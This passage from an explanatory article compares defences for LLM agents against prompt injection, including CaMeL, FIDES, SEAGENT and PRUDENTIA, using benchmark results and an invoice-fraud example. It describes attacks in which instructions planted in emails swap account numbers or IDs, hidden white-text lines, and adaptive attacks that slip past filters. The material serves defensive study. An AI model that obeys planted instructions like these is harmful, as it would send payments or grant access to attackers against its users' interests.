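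The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL reduced the success rate of these attacks to nearly zero while still completing many tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss in completed tasks of up to 30% for systems of this kind.

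AgentDojo may make systems that plan everything in advance look better than they are. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its tasks require the agent to change its plan. They built 60 longer tasks that all require this, and CaMeL succeeded far less often on them. Their count of 6 looks low, since Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on what the agent reads in 44% of the banking tasks alone. But the new tasks do show a limit of CaMeL. It can plan how to "pay the March invoice" before opening the mailbox, but it can't plan how to "do what the supplier asks", because those steps depend on the supplier's message.

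A fixed plan also leaves the values in it open to attack. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, asked a CaMeL agent to give the owner's daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The message contained a planted instruction with a different ID, and the agent followed the correct plan but used that ID, which gave the attacker access.

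Invoice fraud works the same way, with an account number instead of an ID. CaMeL can also apply information-flow rules to its program, but Ji and colleagues don't mention whether these were switched on. A rule that accepted IDs only from a trusted source would have blocked both the attack and the owner's real request.

### FIDES: labels on every value

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also uses a second model without tools, but it attaches a label to every value and checks the labels before each call. For the invoice, it would work roughly as follows:

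1. The mail tool returns the supplier's email. Its text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks the second model to extract the amount and the account number. FIDES stores these in new variables, which are also untrusted.
3. The main model proposes a payment that uses the new variables. It hasn't read the email, so its decision to pay is still trusted, although the account number isn't.
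4. FIDES inserts the values and checks the labels. If the rule for payments requires a trusted account number, it blocks the call.

The assistant could take the account number from the supplier database instead, as long as only finance staff can edit the entry. The amount would still come from the email, so either the employee would have to approve it or a program would have to compare it with the purchase order.

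Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the main model read a variable's contents when it needs them to plan. FIDES then treats the context window as untrusted and blocks later payments.

Costa and colleagues propose an exception for very short answers. If the second model may answer only yes or no, the email can influence the main model by at most one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction, so a rule could accept the answer even though it is untrusted. This seems reasonable for "Does this email contain an invoice?" but dangerous for "Has the supplier's new account been confirmed?", where a single false yes would be enough for the fraudster. Their tests did not include this feature.

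On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o agent. With the variables but no rules, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and obeying what it found. With the rules switched on, none did. The rules also stopped every attack on an agent without variables, so the main benefit of the variables is that the agent can complete more tasks under the same rules:

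| Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-4o | No protection | Rules only | FIDES (rules and variables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The 8% gain highlighted in the paper is relative to the agent with rules only. The average across the four areas fell from 84% with no protection to 50%. Bhattarai and Vu propose a loss of less than 10% as a target for usable protection, and FIDES with GPT-4o fell far short of that.

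Better models should reduce some of the loss. GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of variables, and switching to OpenAI's o1 raised success on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are supposed to prevent.

The zero result is weak evidence that FIDES would stop an attack that changes only the account number, because the rules in the test did not check whether a call's arguments were trusted. FIDES controls what a tool call contains, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the calls.

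Attackers can adapt to a defence, too. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent let 28% through once the attacks could adapt. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions held up better, presumably because they don't have to recognise the attack. Attacks succeeded most often when the user left the agent to decide what to do based on what it read, so an employee is safer asking the assistant to pay a particular invoice than to deal with her mail.

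### SEAGENT: labels on tools and agents

Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAGENT, labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual values. A tool's label covers what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how trusted and private its results are. As the agents work, SEAGENT draws a graph of which tool or agent has passed information to which. It applies mandatory access control, meaning that the agents can't change or bypass its rules. In simplified form, one rule is:

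deny the call if the graph contains a path from tool A to tool B ∧ A returns unchecked outside content ∧ B writes or executes ∧ B's sensitivity is moderate or high

This rule would catch the false report from the mail-reading sub-agent, even if the sub-agent is the company's own, because the graph links the mailbox to the payment service through the sub-agent and the orchestrator. But the rule would also block every genuine payment that starts with an emailed invoice. SEAGENT can prompt the user instead of denying the call, and a company would probably choose that option here.

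On AgentDojo, SEAGENT reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39% to zero. The researchers measured ordinary work on a different set of tasks, API-Bank, so it isn't clear how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the same rules would have blocked. On API-Bank, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% with SEAGENT's memory component switched on. Ji and colleagues see no noticeable degradation in these results, but on tasks with two tools the share fell from 74% to 50%. Another test, in which several agents worked together, had good results, but the rules were switched off, so it doesn't show how they affect ordinary work.

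*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* finds that methods that track variables or run the model several times slow agents down substantially. Checking rules on a graph adds much less delay. SEAGENT's checks took about 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, although its memory component lengthened the shortest API-Bank tasks from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds.

### Who decides what is trusted

All these results assume correct labels. Ji and colleagues state this assumption. They had a language model propose labels, which people then corrected. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company doesn't know in advance where an attacker will plant text, so its labels will be less accurate.

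Two false alarms in the SEAGENT tests came from how Wikipedia was labelled. SEAGENT treated it as unchecked content, so after the agent looked something up there, the rules stopped it from recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent the false alarms, but it would also let planted text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

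It is better to base the label on who can write to the source. Costa and colleagues describe labels whose trust part is the set of people who could have contributed to an item. Combining two items merges their sets. The supplier database would then lose its trusted status if suppliers could change their own bank details through a web form. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that authenticated sources could justify less restrictive labels. A digitally signed invoice might qualify, as long as the supplier keeps the signing key outside its mailbox.

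### When a summary mixes its sources

If a model summarises an email and a database record together, nobody can tell from the summary which words came from which source. FIDES gives the whole summary the most restrictive label of anything the model read, which is safe but often stricter than necessary.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests an alternative, NeuroTaint, which tries to detect whether a source influenced a later tool call. In 140 control cases without any influence, NeuroTaint raised 1 false alarm and FIDES raised 94. NeuroTaint also recognised 37 of 40 cases in which a source changed what the agent did without the agent copying its text, compared with 17 for FIDES. But in 14 separate control cases where several sources covered the same topic, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time and FIDES did so in 9. An invoice task resembles these 14 cases because the email, the order and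 the database record all concern the same supplier.

Costa and colleagues mention a more reliable way to narrow a label. A program identifies the messages that influenced the answer, and the model then answers again with only those messages in its context window. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without access to the other messages.

A summary can be wrong even when its label is correct. For example, a planted instruction could make FIDES's second model return an empty summary, which the label would only mark as untrusted.

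### How many rules a company has to write

Costa and colleagues used only three general rules for all of AgentDojo, and Ji and colleagues used four. Such general rules are blunt, as the blocked invoice payments show. For its important tools, a company would need more specific rules, such as the list of approved accounts in an Omega policy.

Specific rules become harder to write as agents get more tools. Li and colleagues report that Progent, a system that sets rules for each tool, lost much of its usefulness on their tasks, where agents had 33 tools on average compared with 20 in AgentDojo. It therefore makes sense to write rules first for the few tools that can move money or send data out, and to give the agent only the tools it needs.

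### Fewer requests for approval

When a rule blocks a legitimate action, someone has to approve an exception, which brings back the risk that people will approve by habit. Labels can reduce these requests because the assistant asks only when a call breaks a rule. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents using OpenAI's o3-mini needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. An agent that asked before every action with consequences needed about 48, one with label rules needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. All three completed about the same share of tasks.

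Their own system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the main model about the labels and rules, so it can look for a plan that doesn't break the rules. With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19 approvals and FIDES needed 37, but PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73% compared with 76%). Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA on o3-mini completed 59% of the tasks, FIDES completed 50%, and the agent that always asked completed 24%.

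In these tests, the researchers assume that people approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. They cite earlier studies of users who pay less attention to security prompts over time, but they did not test whether people read each request more carefully when there are 19 than when there are 48.

Fewer approval requests can also mean that each one covers more. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to vouch for a whole email, after which the assistant treats its text as trusted. An email with ten tasks then needs one approval instead of ten. But if the supplier's email contains a line in white type, the employee will vouch for text that she can't see. SEAGENT's option to always allow a pattern carries a similar risk, because a single click creates a permanent exception. For payments, the company should switch off such broad approvals and ask about each new account, showing the account number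 and where it came from.
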